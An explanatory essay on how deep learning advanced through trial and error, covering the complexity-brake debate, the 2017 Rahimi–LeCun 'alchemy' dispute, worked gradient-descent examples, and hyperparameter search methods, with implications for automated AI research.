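# Machine learning research as trial and error, and what it implies for automated AI research

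## What is the argument that AI can be improved without being understood?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of today's prominent AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, come from deep learning, the part of the field that uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic loosely modelled on nerve cells. Researchers improve these systems largely by trial and error. They change a method, measure the result and keep what scores better, whether or not anyone can explain the gain. In 2017 the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the field to alchemy for this reason. Other writers argue that if people made AI this much better without understanding it, AI systems that do research could do the same, however complicated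 the technology becomes. This inference, the argument from practice, conflicts with an older claim, the "complexity brake", that the growing difficulty of understanding complex systems will slow progress towards greater intelligence.

### How a neural network learns

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input, such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The model multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and typically replaces negative results with zero or applies a similar function. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones.

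The method for changing them is gradient descent. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how steeply the loss would rise if that one parameter went up a little. The gradient is the full list of slopes, and each training step moves every parameter a short way in the downhill direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

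$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Gradient descent adjusts θ and leaves η alone. Somebody has to choose the learning rate beforehand, along with the number of layers and much else. A setting of this kind, chosen before training and untouched by it, is a hyperparameter.

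Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that a training run performs. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of data, and the largest runs cost so much that researchers try most ideas on small models first. They compare methods on benchmarks, each with a fixed task, a dataset and a score. One benchmark, MATH, is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the coming decade of AI, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner recounts that GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems when the benchmark appeared in 2021. The best models reached 50% within a year or so, and more than 90% by the time he wrote.

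Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They argue that a theory is still hard to develop because enormous numbers of parts interact nonlinearly and the outcome depends subtly on the hyperparameters.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves centred their October 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", on complexity. They were answering the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. Kurzweil relied on what he named the Law of Accelerating Returns. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces, he expected the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as about 20,000 years at the present rate, because measures such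 as chip speed grow exponentially and the growth rate itself grows.

Allen and Greaves replied that faster chips would only run existing software faster. They thought that building smarter software required first understanding human cognition scientifically, and that this work had barely begun. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, breaks their case down into three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

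Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself), and they saw no sign that it was accelerating exponentially. The same lack of knowledge limits duplication, because a scan shows a brain's parts but not how they behave. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is likewise not enough to simulate a bird flying, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses. AI research seemed far from building an intelligence from scratch, and they saw no reliable exponential progress there either.

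Allen and Greaves attributed the slow progress to a complexity brake, meaning that each advance in knowledge uncovers a next level more complicated than the last. In brain research, for example, the closer researchers look, the more variation among neurons they find. The two held that AI research faces the brake too. AI Impacts objects that they asserted the rates of progress without measuring them. Without estimates of both how fast a field is moving and how far it has to go, we can't tell whether it will reach its goal by a particular date.

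Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*. He began by complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book apparently without reading it, had cited only an essay from 2001, and had not answered the book's arguments. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) had already challenged the demand for understanding in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, writing that the singularity "does not require understanding".

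That phrase fits the argument from practice, but Cannon's reasons had nothing to do with machine learning. He argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. The resolution of brain scans was growing exponentially, and he thought a detailed enough copy of a brain would think, provided that thought depends on the brain's pattern and not its material. He answered the objection that a scan captures the brain's state but not its function by saying that scanners could gain detail in time as well as in space, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging. If he was right, people could reach human-level intelligence by copying the brain, but it would not follow that they could improve a design they do not understand. His case also rested on a forecast about scanners, whereas the argument from practice rests on a track record.

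### The argument from practice

Building AI from scratch is the approach that has worked so far. Deep learning advanced a long way without a science of human cognition. The argument has the following steps.

1. People have improved AI greatly.
2. They did so largely without theory, meaning an account from which one can derive, before running a method, how it will behave.
3. So improving AI does not require understanding it.
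4. Automated researchers, that is, AI systems that propose, run and interpret machine learning experiments, can carry out the same process.

Therefore growing complexity need not stop them.

Few people would dispute that AI has improved. Besides the MATH scores, there is evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. It measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

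The most useful testimony that machine learning lacks a theory comes from people who would like to have one. In a paper arguing that a theory is now emerging, Simon and colleagues write that the methods for training neural networks came largely from trial and error.

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument that AI research can be automated. He describes an AI researcher's job as a loop of reading the literature and thinking of new questions, writing experiments to test them, and interpreting the results. All of this happens on a computer, so it doesn't require robots or a laboratory. He also stresses how "straightforward and hacky" some of the decade's biggest breakthroughs were, and gives three examples.

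One is normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep their average and spread steady. Another is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). Aschenbrenner's remaining example is scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. OpenAI researchers published an influential set in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla project corrected it two years later. Aschenbrenner attributes the correction to fixing an implementation bug. From such cases he concludes that "AI research can be automated", and he thought, by simple extrapolation, that AI systems could reach the level of the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

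Clark reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, occasionally change the field. But mostly, people take a system that works, enlarge it, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and enlarge it again, which Clark calls "meat and potatoes" work. He doubts that AI systems can yet invent radical new ideas but suspects that they may not have to, although progress would be slower without such ideas. He also concedes that it is unclear how much of AI research, as distinct from AI engineering, these systems can take over.

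Neither of them quite asserts that improvement requires no understanding. Cannon came closest to saying it, about a different technology. Aschenbrenner does address an objection similar to the complexity brake, that ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He accepts this, but argues that research effort will grow far more than past progress has needed. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote, and he estimated that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million. His argument relies on research labour becoming abundant, so it would stand even if understanding mattered a good deal, and a reader who rejects step 3 may still accept it.

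His list of simple changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change that is easy to state may be very hard to find. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects examples. One is to replace negative numbers with zero. Researchers had started with a smoother formula, the sigmoid, for good reasons, including its links to probability theory, but it tends to produce tiny gradients, which stall learning. Another is to shrink the random starting weights so that the numbers do not explode as they pass through the layers. According to the website, that trick came six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943. Slow computers may account for part of the delay, since a trick for training deep networks has little use until computers are fast enough to train them.

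### Four grades of understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding", which can mean at least four things: having a recipe that works, knowing which parts of it matter, having a measured law that predicts results not yet seen, or having a theory from which the results follow. The learning rate shows how much these differ.

The recipe is a number that worked for someone else on a similar model. Much teaching consists of such advice. For example, the MIT lecturer Phillip Isola introduced one class of his 2024 deep learning course as practical heuristics and hacks from his own experience, with less formal theory than usual.

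The researcher tests whether the learning rate matters by training the model several times and changing only that setting, then does the same with other settings. She may find that tripling the learning rate ruins the run while tripling another setting has little effect. She then knows which settings to spend her effort on, though only for models like the one she tested.

To obtain a measured law, a researcher trains models of several sizes, finds the best learning rate for each, and fits a curve through the results. If the points lie close to the curve, she can use it to estimate the best learning rate for a model ten times larger and avoid an expensive search. Simon and colleagues liken the simple empirical laws of deep learning to those of Kepler and Ohm. Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. The fitted curve likewise doesn't explain why the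 best learning rate changes with model size, and the researcher has no guarantee that it holds beyond the sizes she measured or after a change in the network's design.

A theory would give her the learning rate without any of these runs, and in a toy case she can have one. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and its loss is ½hθ², a bowl that is steeper when the curvature h is larger. The slope at any point is hθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηh)θ. Training approaches the bottom of the bowl only if the multiplier 1 − ηh is between −1 and 1, so anyone who knows h can work out on paper that η must be positive and smaller than 2/h. If h = 4, the limit is 0.5. A learning rate of 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.6 at each step, and the loss falls quickly. A learning rate of 0.6 multiplies θ by −1.4, so θ switches sides of the bowl at each step and moves further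 from the bottom.

A real network can have hundreds of billions of parameters. The curvature of its loss differs between directions and changes during training, partly in response to the learning rate itself. Theorists have derived parts of the answer, such as how some settings should change as a network grows wider. But they cannot in general derive the best learning rate from a description of the network and its data, and Simon and colleagues still list greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning among the goals of a future theory. So a researcher can have a good recipe, know that the learning rate matters, and predict its best value from a curve without having a theory that explains it.

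Theory does sometimes fully explain even the tricks that look like hacks, such as shrinking a network's starting weights. Each unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. If the inputs and weights are all of size about 1, the sum typically has a size of about √n. For 10,000 inputs that is 100, so after three such layers the numbers have grown a millionfold. Dividing the weights by √n cancels the growth. Simon and colleagues note that this rule follows easily from the central limit theorem, the standard result on sums of many random quantities.

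By these grades, people improved AI without theoretical understanding, but they had much of the rest. Researchers knew a fair amount about which parts mattered, and Aschenbrenner himself describes the usual method as testing at small scale and extrapolating with scaling laws. This history is therefore evidence against Allen and Greaves's view that a science of cognition must come first. But it includes no example of a field that improved AI with recipes alone. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to develop "far deeper intuitions" about machine learning than any human has, rather than rely only on recipes. He suggests that they might start by building a basic science of how to predict large training runs from small ones.

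## What was the 2017 dispute over alchemy about?

Rahimi, who worked at Google, and Recht, a professor at Berkeley, made their comparison with alchemy while accepting an award for a method that came with a theory. It was the test of time award, which the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) gives to an older paper that has lasted. NeurIPS lists the 2017 winner as their 2007 paper "Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines". A kernel machine makes predictions from how similar a new example is to the ones it has seen. The straightforward way to train one requires a table of similarities between every pair of training examples, which for 100,000 examples means 10 billion entries. Rahimi and Recht instead described each example by a list of randomly chosen features. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives roughly the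 right similarity. With a thousand features per example, the table shrinks to 100 million entries, and probability theory puts a limit on the error.

Rahimi delivered the 23-minute speech, which is titled "Back When We Were Kids" in the notes on *Ali Rahimi's Talk at NIPS*. He granted that alchemy worked up to a point. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medications, and compared these with machines that beat human Go players and recognise objects and voices. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle 2,000 years of their theories. Rahimi objected to building "systems that govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue" on methods of this kind, and wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

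This is an objection to relying on the systems, and it doesn't settle whether trial and error can keep improving them. Someone could accept the whole argument from practice and still not want a hospital to depend on the result. But in the speech Rahimi also criticized the research itself, saying that the field's understanding of its techniques was falling behind its practical successes. To remedy this, Rahimi and Recht asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems", and Rahimi used gradient descent to show why the field needed them.

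### The gradient descent example

Rahimi's example was a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights and then by another, giving W₁W₂x. Its task was to imitate a fixed matrix A, so that W₁W₂x = Ax. A perfect solution exists, because W₁ can equal A while W₂ leaves x unchanged.

The choice of A made the problem difficult. A matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. The matrix in the speech had a condition number of 10²⁰. Gradient descent made little progress even though it had not reached a minimum of the loss.

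A simpler problem shows why a large condition number slows gradient descent down. Suppose the loss has two parameters, a and b, and both should be zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_1 a^2 + h_2 b^2\right), \qquad k = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

The curvature h₁ is large and h₂ is small, so the bowl is steep along a and nearly flat along b, and k is the condition number. As with the single-parameter bowl in the previous section, each step multiplies a by 1 − ηh₁ and b by 1 − ηh₂. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate to less than 2/h₁. A sensible choice is η = 1/h₁, which brings a to zero in one step. The same choice multiplies b by only 1 − 1/k. After t steps, b has shrunk to

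$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^t \approx e^{-t/k}$$

of its starting value. To cut it a hundredfold we need e^(−t/k) = 1/100, so t is k times the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6k steps.

For k = 1,000 that is 4,600 steps, and for k = 100,000 it is 460,000. For k = 10²⁰, a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 15 million years. A learning rate close to the limit of 2/h₁ roughly halves these figures, but the last case would still take about 7 million years.

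Anyone watching only the loss could easily think that training had finished. If h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.00001 and both parameters start at 1, the loss begins at about 0.5 and falls to 0.000005 after one step. A thousand steps later, the loss has hardly changed and b is still at 0.99.

The second layer matters in Rahimi's example. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a one-layer network learns every direction of A at the same speed, however badly conditioned A is. For a single direction that A stretches by s, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, u and v, has error e = uv − s. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes u by −ηev and v by −ηeu, which changes their product by about −ηe(u² + v²). When the two weights are nearly equal and close to a solution, u² + v² is about 2s, so each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 2ηs. Directions with a small s therefore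 take proportionally longer to learn, and the largest s limits the learning rate. In this balanced case, the number of steps again grows with the condition number.

A colleague told Rahimi and Recht that 10²⁰ seemed high. It is high for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 significant digits. If the largest stretch is 1, the smallest is 10⁻²⁰, and a computer adding the two gets exactly 1. A diagonal matrix could hold both numbers in separate entries, but each entry of a general matrix mixes contributions from all the directions. The rounding errors, at around 10⁻¹⁶, are then some ten thousand times larger than the smallest stretch, so the stored matrix would contain rounding noise in place of a direction that could be learned in the speech's mathematics.

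The objection is right about the number, but the example still holds. Rahimi and Recht reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published within a week of the conference, that a condition number of 10⁵ gives similar behaviour, which leaves about eleven digits of precision to spare.

They also had to correct another example. An engineer named Boris had found that training failed after a change in how his software rounded numbers, and Rahimi had presented this as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is. Boris was using Adam, a popular variant that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. A setting called β₂, normally 0.999, is the weight given to the old measure at each update, and the new gradient gets the remaining 0.001. The rounding turned 0.999 into 1, which left no weight for new gradients and led to divisions by zero, so the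 fault was an ordinary software bug. Two other examples still held. In both, adding up the same numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to very different solutions, because computers round after each addition. The correction rather supports the request made in the speech, since tracing the failure to its cause produced a simple explanation.

In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht explained that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or a relative such as Adam can fit it. In their view, gradient descent isn't especially good at learning, and the designs that survive are the ones that suit it. They added that a faster optimizer may reach a lower error on the training data and then do worse on new data. A toy problem on which gradient descent fails is therefore weak evidence that it will fail on a design chosen because it succeeds. But the example does show that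 a flat loss curve doesn't mean training has found a minimum.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had done much to develop neural networks for images, answered the next day in a Facebook post, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but he thought that inventing "new methods, new techniques, and yes, new tricks" is another important goal, and that the inventions usually come before the understanding. He said the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before flight aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. He thought this happens because theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

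LeCun's central charge was that Rahimi's attitude is dangerous, and he based it on the field's own history. A convex loss has the shape of a single bowl, so walking downhill always leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and nobody could guarantee where its training would end. For that reason, as LeCun tells it, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. They turned to convex methods with proofs, to what he called glorified template matching, or "even 1957-style random feature methods". The last phrase was a dig at the paper that had just won the prize. (1957 is the year of the perceptron, an early neural network with random connections in its first layer.)

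He compared this behaviour to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. He wrote that criticising the field for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, who explained heat and energy. He pointed out that he organised workshops to bring mathematicians into deep learning, and he told Rahimi to "fix it" by working on the theory himself.

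LeCun's best evidence is the history, in which a demand for proof helped steer researchers away from methods that later became dominant. That demand probably doesn't fully explain the delay, because neural networks also needed faster computers and larger datasets. The history counts against Rahimi only if he was asking people to drop methods that lack a proof.

### Rahimi's answer

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi thanked LeCun and said that another researcher, Moritz Hardt, had given him the same advice a year earlier, which was to fix the problem. Rahimi had found progress hard with a small group, and his talk was a plea for help. He wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory," and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He thought the problem was one of pedagogy, by which he meant how people in the field explain things to each other.

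Rahimi supposed that LeCun had become good at building deep networks by running more experiments than almost anyone. A newcomer without that experience sees something like magic, because researchers talk about entire models and seldom about small parts whose behaviour they can explain. Rahimi agreed that "alchemical approaches are important", since they speed research up and fix immediate problems, and said he had the deepest respect for people who quickly build intuitions and then working systems. He wanted them to share "pedagogical nuggets", the simple experiments and simple theorems he had described in his speech, so that others could become nearly as productive.

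According to Rahimi, the best builders had more than recipes. They had learned from long experience what would probably work, and had written little of it down. Accounts of the dispute often leave this out, but it changes what the dispute can tell us about automated research. If he was right, the absence of a theory doesn't show that people made progress without understanding anything. An automated researcher would need to acquire the builders' knowledge, whether from the experiments it runs or from whatever they can put into words.

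LeCun replied again and, according to Synced, agreed about pedagogy. He liked simple, general theorems but doubted that neural networks would ever have simple ones. He compared neural networks to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and to the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity. In both cases, physicists know the exact rules but generally have no formula for the outcome, so they compute it step by step.

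The comparison suits neural networks, whose training rule fits on one line, but it allows for more understanding than it may seem to. Engineers can't solve the equations of airflow around a wing by hand, yet they know how to scale up measurements from a small model in a wind tunnel. The fitted curves for the learning rate provide similar knowledge, and Simon and colleagues expect that many more such regularities exist. LeCun's doubt was about theorems, so it doesn't apply to simple experiments.

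### Better experiments

*An Addendum to Alchemy* took Rahimi's answer further, defining rigor mainly as "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". Rahimi and Recht complained that in machine learning, empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. They had in mind the controlled experiments that an experimental physicist runs to explain a complex system. They denied wanting the field to slow down and asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". They considered "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

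They admitted that some of their language had backfired. The speech had mentioned "rigor police" and named four colleagues. They meant an inner voice that asks whether you would dare to present an argument to those people, and they did not want actual enforcers. Rahimi had also panicked on stage and left out a sentence. After saying that nobody understands batch normalization, one of the rescaling tricks that Aschenbrenner counts among the decade's breakthroughs, he was supposed to add that it works amazingly well in practice. LeCun was responding to the speech without that sentence, and he complained that it suggested the old NIPS, with its "theoretically correct" methods, had been better.

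By this point the two sides agreed that the methods work, that nobody can fully explain why, that explanations are worth having, and that researchers should keep inventing without waiting for them. Yiran Chen of Duke University, whom Synced quoted as a peacemaker, thought that LeCun had overreacted and that the positions hardly contradicted each other. The two sides still disagreed about how far a good score justifies a method and how much effort researchers should move from inventing to explaining.

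*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), an essay by the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, was mainly about how researchers evaluate their methods. Huszár accepted methods that lack a theory but not loose evaluation, and he thought LeCun had argued against points Rahimi never made. He wrote that getting a new deep learning idea to work is a fragile process in which nothing works until suddenly something does, and it is often unclear what made the difference. Researchers run countless experiments and report the best result, a problem statisticians call multiple testing. If a change has no effect, but each trial has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent trials looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

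Huszár also complained that researchers resist theory when it does arrive. He had found theoretical problems in scheduled sampling, which trains a text generator partly on its own output, and in elastic weight consolidation, which is meant to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. Reviewers answered that the methods worked on real problems. People also argued that scheduled sampling must be correct because it had come first in a benchmark competition. Huszár replied that it is still a problem if a method works for different reasons from those its inventors gave. This bears on the argument from practice more directly than the missing theorems do. If researchers are wrong about why a method works, they may keep the wrong part of it when they build the next one, and they can't detect that mistake from a high score.

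Huszár also thought the field rewarded the wrong mix of work. He pictured machine learning as a graph in which the points are methods and the links are explanations or analogies. Researchers can add a new point, find a link between existing points, or fill in a gap in a pattern. They celebrate new points, and pressure to publish encourages them to fill gaps. He wanted more credit for finding links, because links let people generalise a technique and make more predictable progress.

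In 2018 Rahimi, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko wrote a workshop paper about evaluation, *Winner's Curse?*. The title comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Likewise, the method with the best score among many may owe part of its lead to luck or more careful tuning. The four argued that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of new results, and they recommended practices such as reporting how each method was tuned and testing it with its parts removed one at a time. Matthew Hutson covered the renewed criticism for *Science* that May. LeCun told him that moving too much effort from new techniques to basic understanding could slow innovation.

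The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought that LeCun was partly right. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Barak recalled that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for a fast algorithm), had warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms that fail to meet it. But Barak argued that when the aim is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start under the street light, with the simplest case, and then extend the light. He suggested that superintelligent robots might search for their keys this way, by making observations under the light and extrapolating to the dark. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to do something similar when they use small training runs to predict large ones. Rahimi's two-layer linear network is also a simple case of this kind. Nobody would deploy it, but one can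 work out on paper what it does.

### Later verdicts

The word "alchemy" stayed in use after the dispute, including among some of the most successful builders. In May 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described training a neural network as "a process of maybe alchemy or transmutation", according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*. He said that OpenAI had not built ChatGPT directly but had built a process that extracts something from data, and that the result was so mysterious that one could study it for years. The training process and the trained model are therefore separate things that one might fail to understand. The argument from practice is mostly about the process, since that is what researchers change. Rahimi's worry about health care applies at least as much to the model, which will make the decisions.

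VentureBeat also reported a new exchange over LeCun's historical examples. LeCun still called deep learning engineering science, like the telescope and the steam engine. The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected that such engineering rested on natural science that people already understood, whereas the builders of large language models have no comparable science to build on. A columnist in Quanta Magazine (2021) had extended the question to other sciences, suggesting that drug discovery and particle physics may end up relying on a method nobody can explain if they hand more of their work to deep learning.

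In 2017 LeCun took the comparison to alchemy as an insult. In 2024 Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, whose research aims to make deep learning more robust, explainable and rigorous, gave a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. The talk, *Is this really science?* (Kolter, 2024), was subtitled "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

Philosophers have challenged the idea of theory-free learning on different grounds. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning can't draw conclusions from data alone, because any formal method of induction needs concepts or theoretical assumptions, such as what to measure and which examples count as alike. This is a different sense of "theory" from the one Rahimi and LeCun argued over. A researcher can make all those assumptions and still be unable to derive how a network will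 behave. Andrews's point is compatible with the claim that people improved AI without such derivations, but it means that their trial and error always relied on prior assumptions.

The worry about evaluation has grown. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, write that testing of generative AI has reached a crisis point. Older benchmarks suited systems that sort inputs into known categories. Generative models accept and produce an almost unlimited range of text or images, often with no single right answer. They propose competitions as a remedy. Competitions may well produce fairer scores, but Huszár's example of scheduled sampling shows that a method can win one while its inventors are mistaken about why it works.

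In 2017 Recht and Rahimi lamented that the field equated empiricism with beating benchmarks, but Recht now speaks more warmly of its habits. Recht (2025) writes in *Metascience of pull requests* that machine learning has thrived on "frictionless reproducibility", meaning shared data, code that anyone can rerun, and competitive testing. He still wants an explanation, but now of the practice itself, and he regrets that people seem keener to devise new statistical tests than to find out why it works so well. He also notes that researchers often don't know what data a model was trained on, even if it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and adjust, and that this limits what they can learn from it. If trial and error succeeded because thousands of people could check and reuse each other's results, an automated researcher working on secret models inside one company would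 not automatically have that advantage.

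## How are hyperparameters found?

Nobody can derive the best learning rate for a large network on paper, so researchers have to find it by experiment. The same is true of many other hyperparameters, such as the batch size, which is the amount of training data averaged over before each step of gradient descent. Each trial is a training run, usually scored on a holdout set, which is data the model did not train on. The methods for choosing trials differ in how many runs they need and how much the researcher must know or assume beforehand.

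### Hand tuning

The simplest way is for a person to find them by trial and error. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a version known as "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, in which graduate students do the search. The students start from an existing design, measure its score and modify it. When a change helps a little, they make more changes in the same direction until the score stops improving, by which point they often have a result they can publish. They come up with an explanation only afterwards. Gencoglu and his co-authors object that this makes it harder to tell why a method works.

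People who are good at tuning by hand know which hyperparameters deserve the most attention. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) quotes an account by Hugo Larochelle and colleagues of how they tuned deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with as many as 32 hyperparameters. Larochelle's team began with a fairly small network and tried a few learning rates, usually between 0.1 and 0.0001, choosing the next values according to whether the error had risen or fallen. Once they had good learning rates, they considered a larger network. They had no theory of the learning rate, but they spent most of their time on the learning rates because they had found that these mattered much more than the size of the network.

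### Grids and random draws

In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program tries every combination, without anyone having to judge which ones to try. Six hyperparameters with five values each require 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, which would take almost two years at an hour per run. A deep belief network with 32 hyperparameters would need over four billion runs, even with only two values for each.

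In random search, the researcher gives a range for each hyperparameter and the program draws every value at random from its range. Suppose we want at least one draw from the best 5% of all the settings in those ranges. Each draw misses with probability 0.95, so the chance that 60 draws include a hit is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

Sixty random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the best 5% of settings, whether there are two hyperparameters or two hundred, because the formula doesn't depend on their number. But the best 5% of settings may not score within 5% of the best possible result, and if the researcher chose poor ranges, even the best settings in them may be poor. If only one setting in a thousand is good, it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one.

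Random search has the largest advantage over grid search when only a few of the hyperparameters matter. Suppose that only the learning rate matters in the grid of 15,625 runs. The grid tests just five learning rates, repeating each one 3,125 times while varying the other hyperparameters, whereas sixty random draws test sixty different learning rates. If the good learning rates all lie between two of the grid's five values, the grid misses them.

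Bergstra and Bengio tuned small neural networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image datasets and found that only one to four of the seven had much influence on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that mattered changed from one dataset to the next, so nobody could have known in advance which ones to leave out of a grid. Eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged about 100 trials.

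They also compared random search with the hand tuning by Larochelle's team. With 128 random trials per dataset, random search found a better deep belief network on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The hand tuners had used 41 trials on average, but they could react to each result and carried experience from one dataset to the next. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, a 2011 paper with Bergstra as first author, likewise notes that people can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible. But other researchers find it difficult to reproduce a search that depended on somebody's judgement.

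### Using the results so far

Bayesian optimization automates part of what the hand tuner does. After each run, the program fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For every untried setting λ, this model gives a range of losses with their probabilities. A common rule is to try the setting with the largest expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(L_{\text{best}} - L(\lambda),\, 0\right)\right]$$

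Here L_best is the lowest loss found so far and L(λ) is the uncertain loss at the new setting. Suppose L_best is 2.50. Setting A will almost certainly give 2.49, so its expected improvement is 0.01. Setting B has an even chance of giving 2.40 or 2.70. Its average loss is worse than the current best, but a bad result wastes only one run. Its expected improvement is therefore half of 0.10, or 0.05, which is higher than A's, so the program tries B.

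This method assumes that past runs help predict how untried settings will perform, typically because similar settings give similar losses. That assumption worked well for deep belief networks. In the 2011 paper, Bergstra and his co-authors found random search unreliable on the hardest of these tuning problems, while two methods based on expected improvement did significantly better than the best previously published results.

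Other methods save computing time by stopping weak runs early. Suppose a full run takes 64 hours. In successive halving, a program might start runs with 64 different settings and stop the worse half after one hour. It stops the worse half of the survivors after two hours, again after four, and so on, until a single run completes all 64 hours. This takes 256 hours in total, compared with 4,096 for running every setting to the end. The method relies on early scores to predict final ones, so it will discard a setting that learns slowly at first but would have won. Hyperband hedges against this by repeating successive halving with different compromises, from many settings with severe early cuts to a few settings that all train in full.

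Population-based training changes the hyperparameters while the models train. A program trains, say, 20 models side by side with different hyperparameters. At intervals, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of the weakest models with those of stronger ones, then alters the copied hyperparameters slightly, for example by raising or lowering the learning rate by 20%. The learning rate therefore follows a schedule instead of staying fixed. For this to work, a model that is ahead partway through must be a good starting point for the rest of training, and the researchers must be able to pay for training all 20 models at once.

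More elaborate searches don't always beat simple ones. Gencoglu and colleagues cite Li and Talwalkar's work on automatically designing network architectures, where random search with early stopping was competitive on two benchmark tasks.

### When a full run is too expensive to repeat

All of these methods require many runs, which rules them out for the largest models. If one run occupies a laboratory's computers for two months, 60 consecutive runs would take ten years. Researchers instead search mostly with proxy experiments, small training runs that they use to predict what will work in a large one.

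Small runs save a lot of computation. Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. If both N and D are cut to a tenth, a hundred small runs take about as much computation as one full run.

The best settings change with model size. Researchers can deal with this by rescaling parts of the network according to a theory, so that the best learning rate stays about the same as the network grows wider. Alternatively, they can fit a curve to the best settings for small models and extend it to larger ones, which requires no theory.

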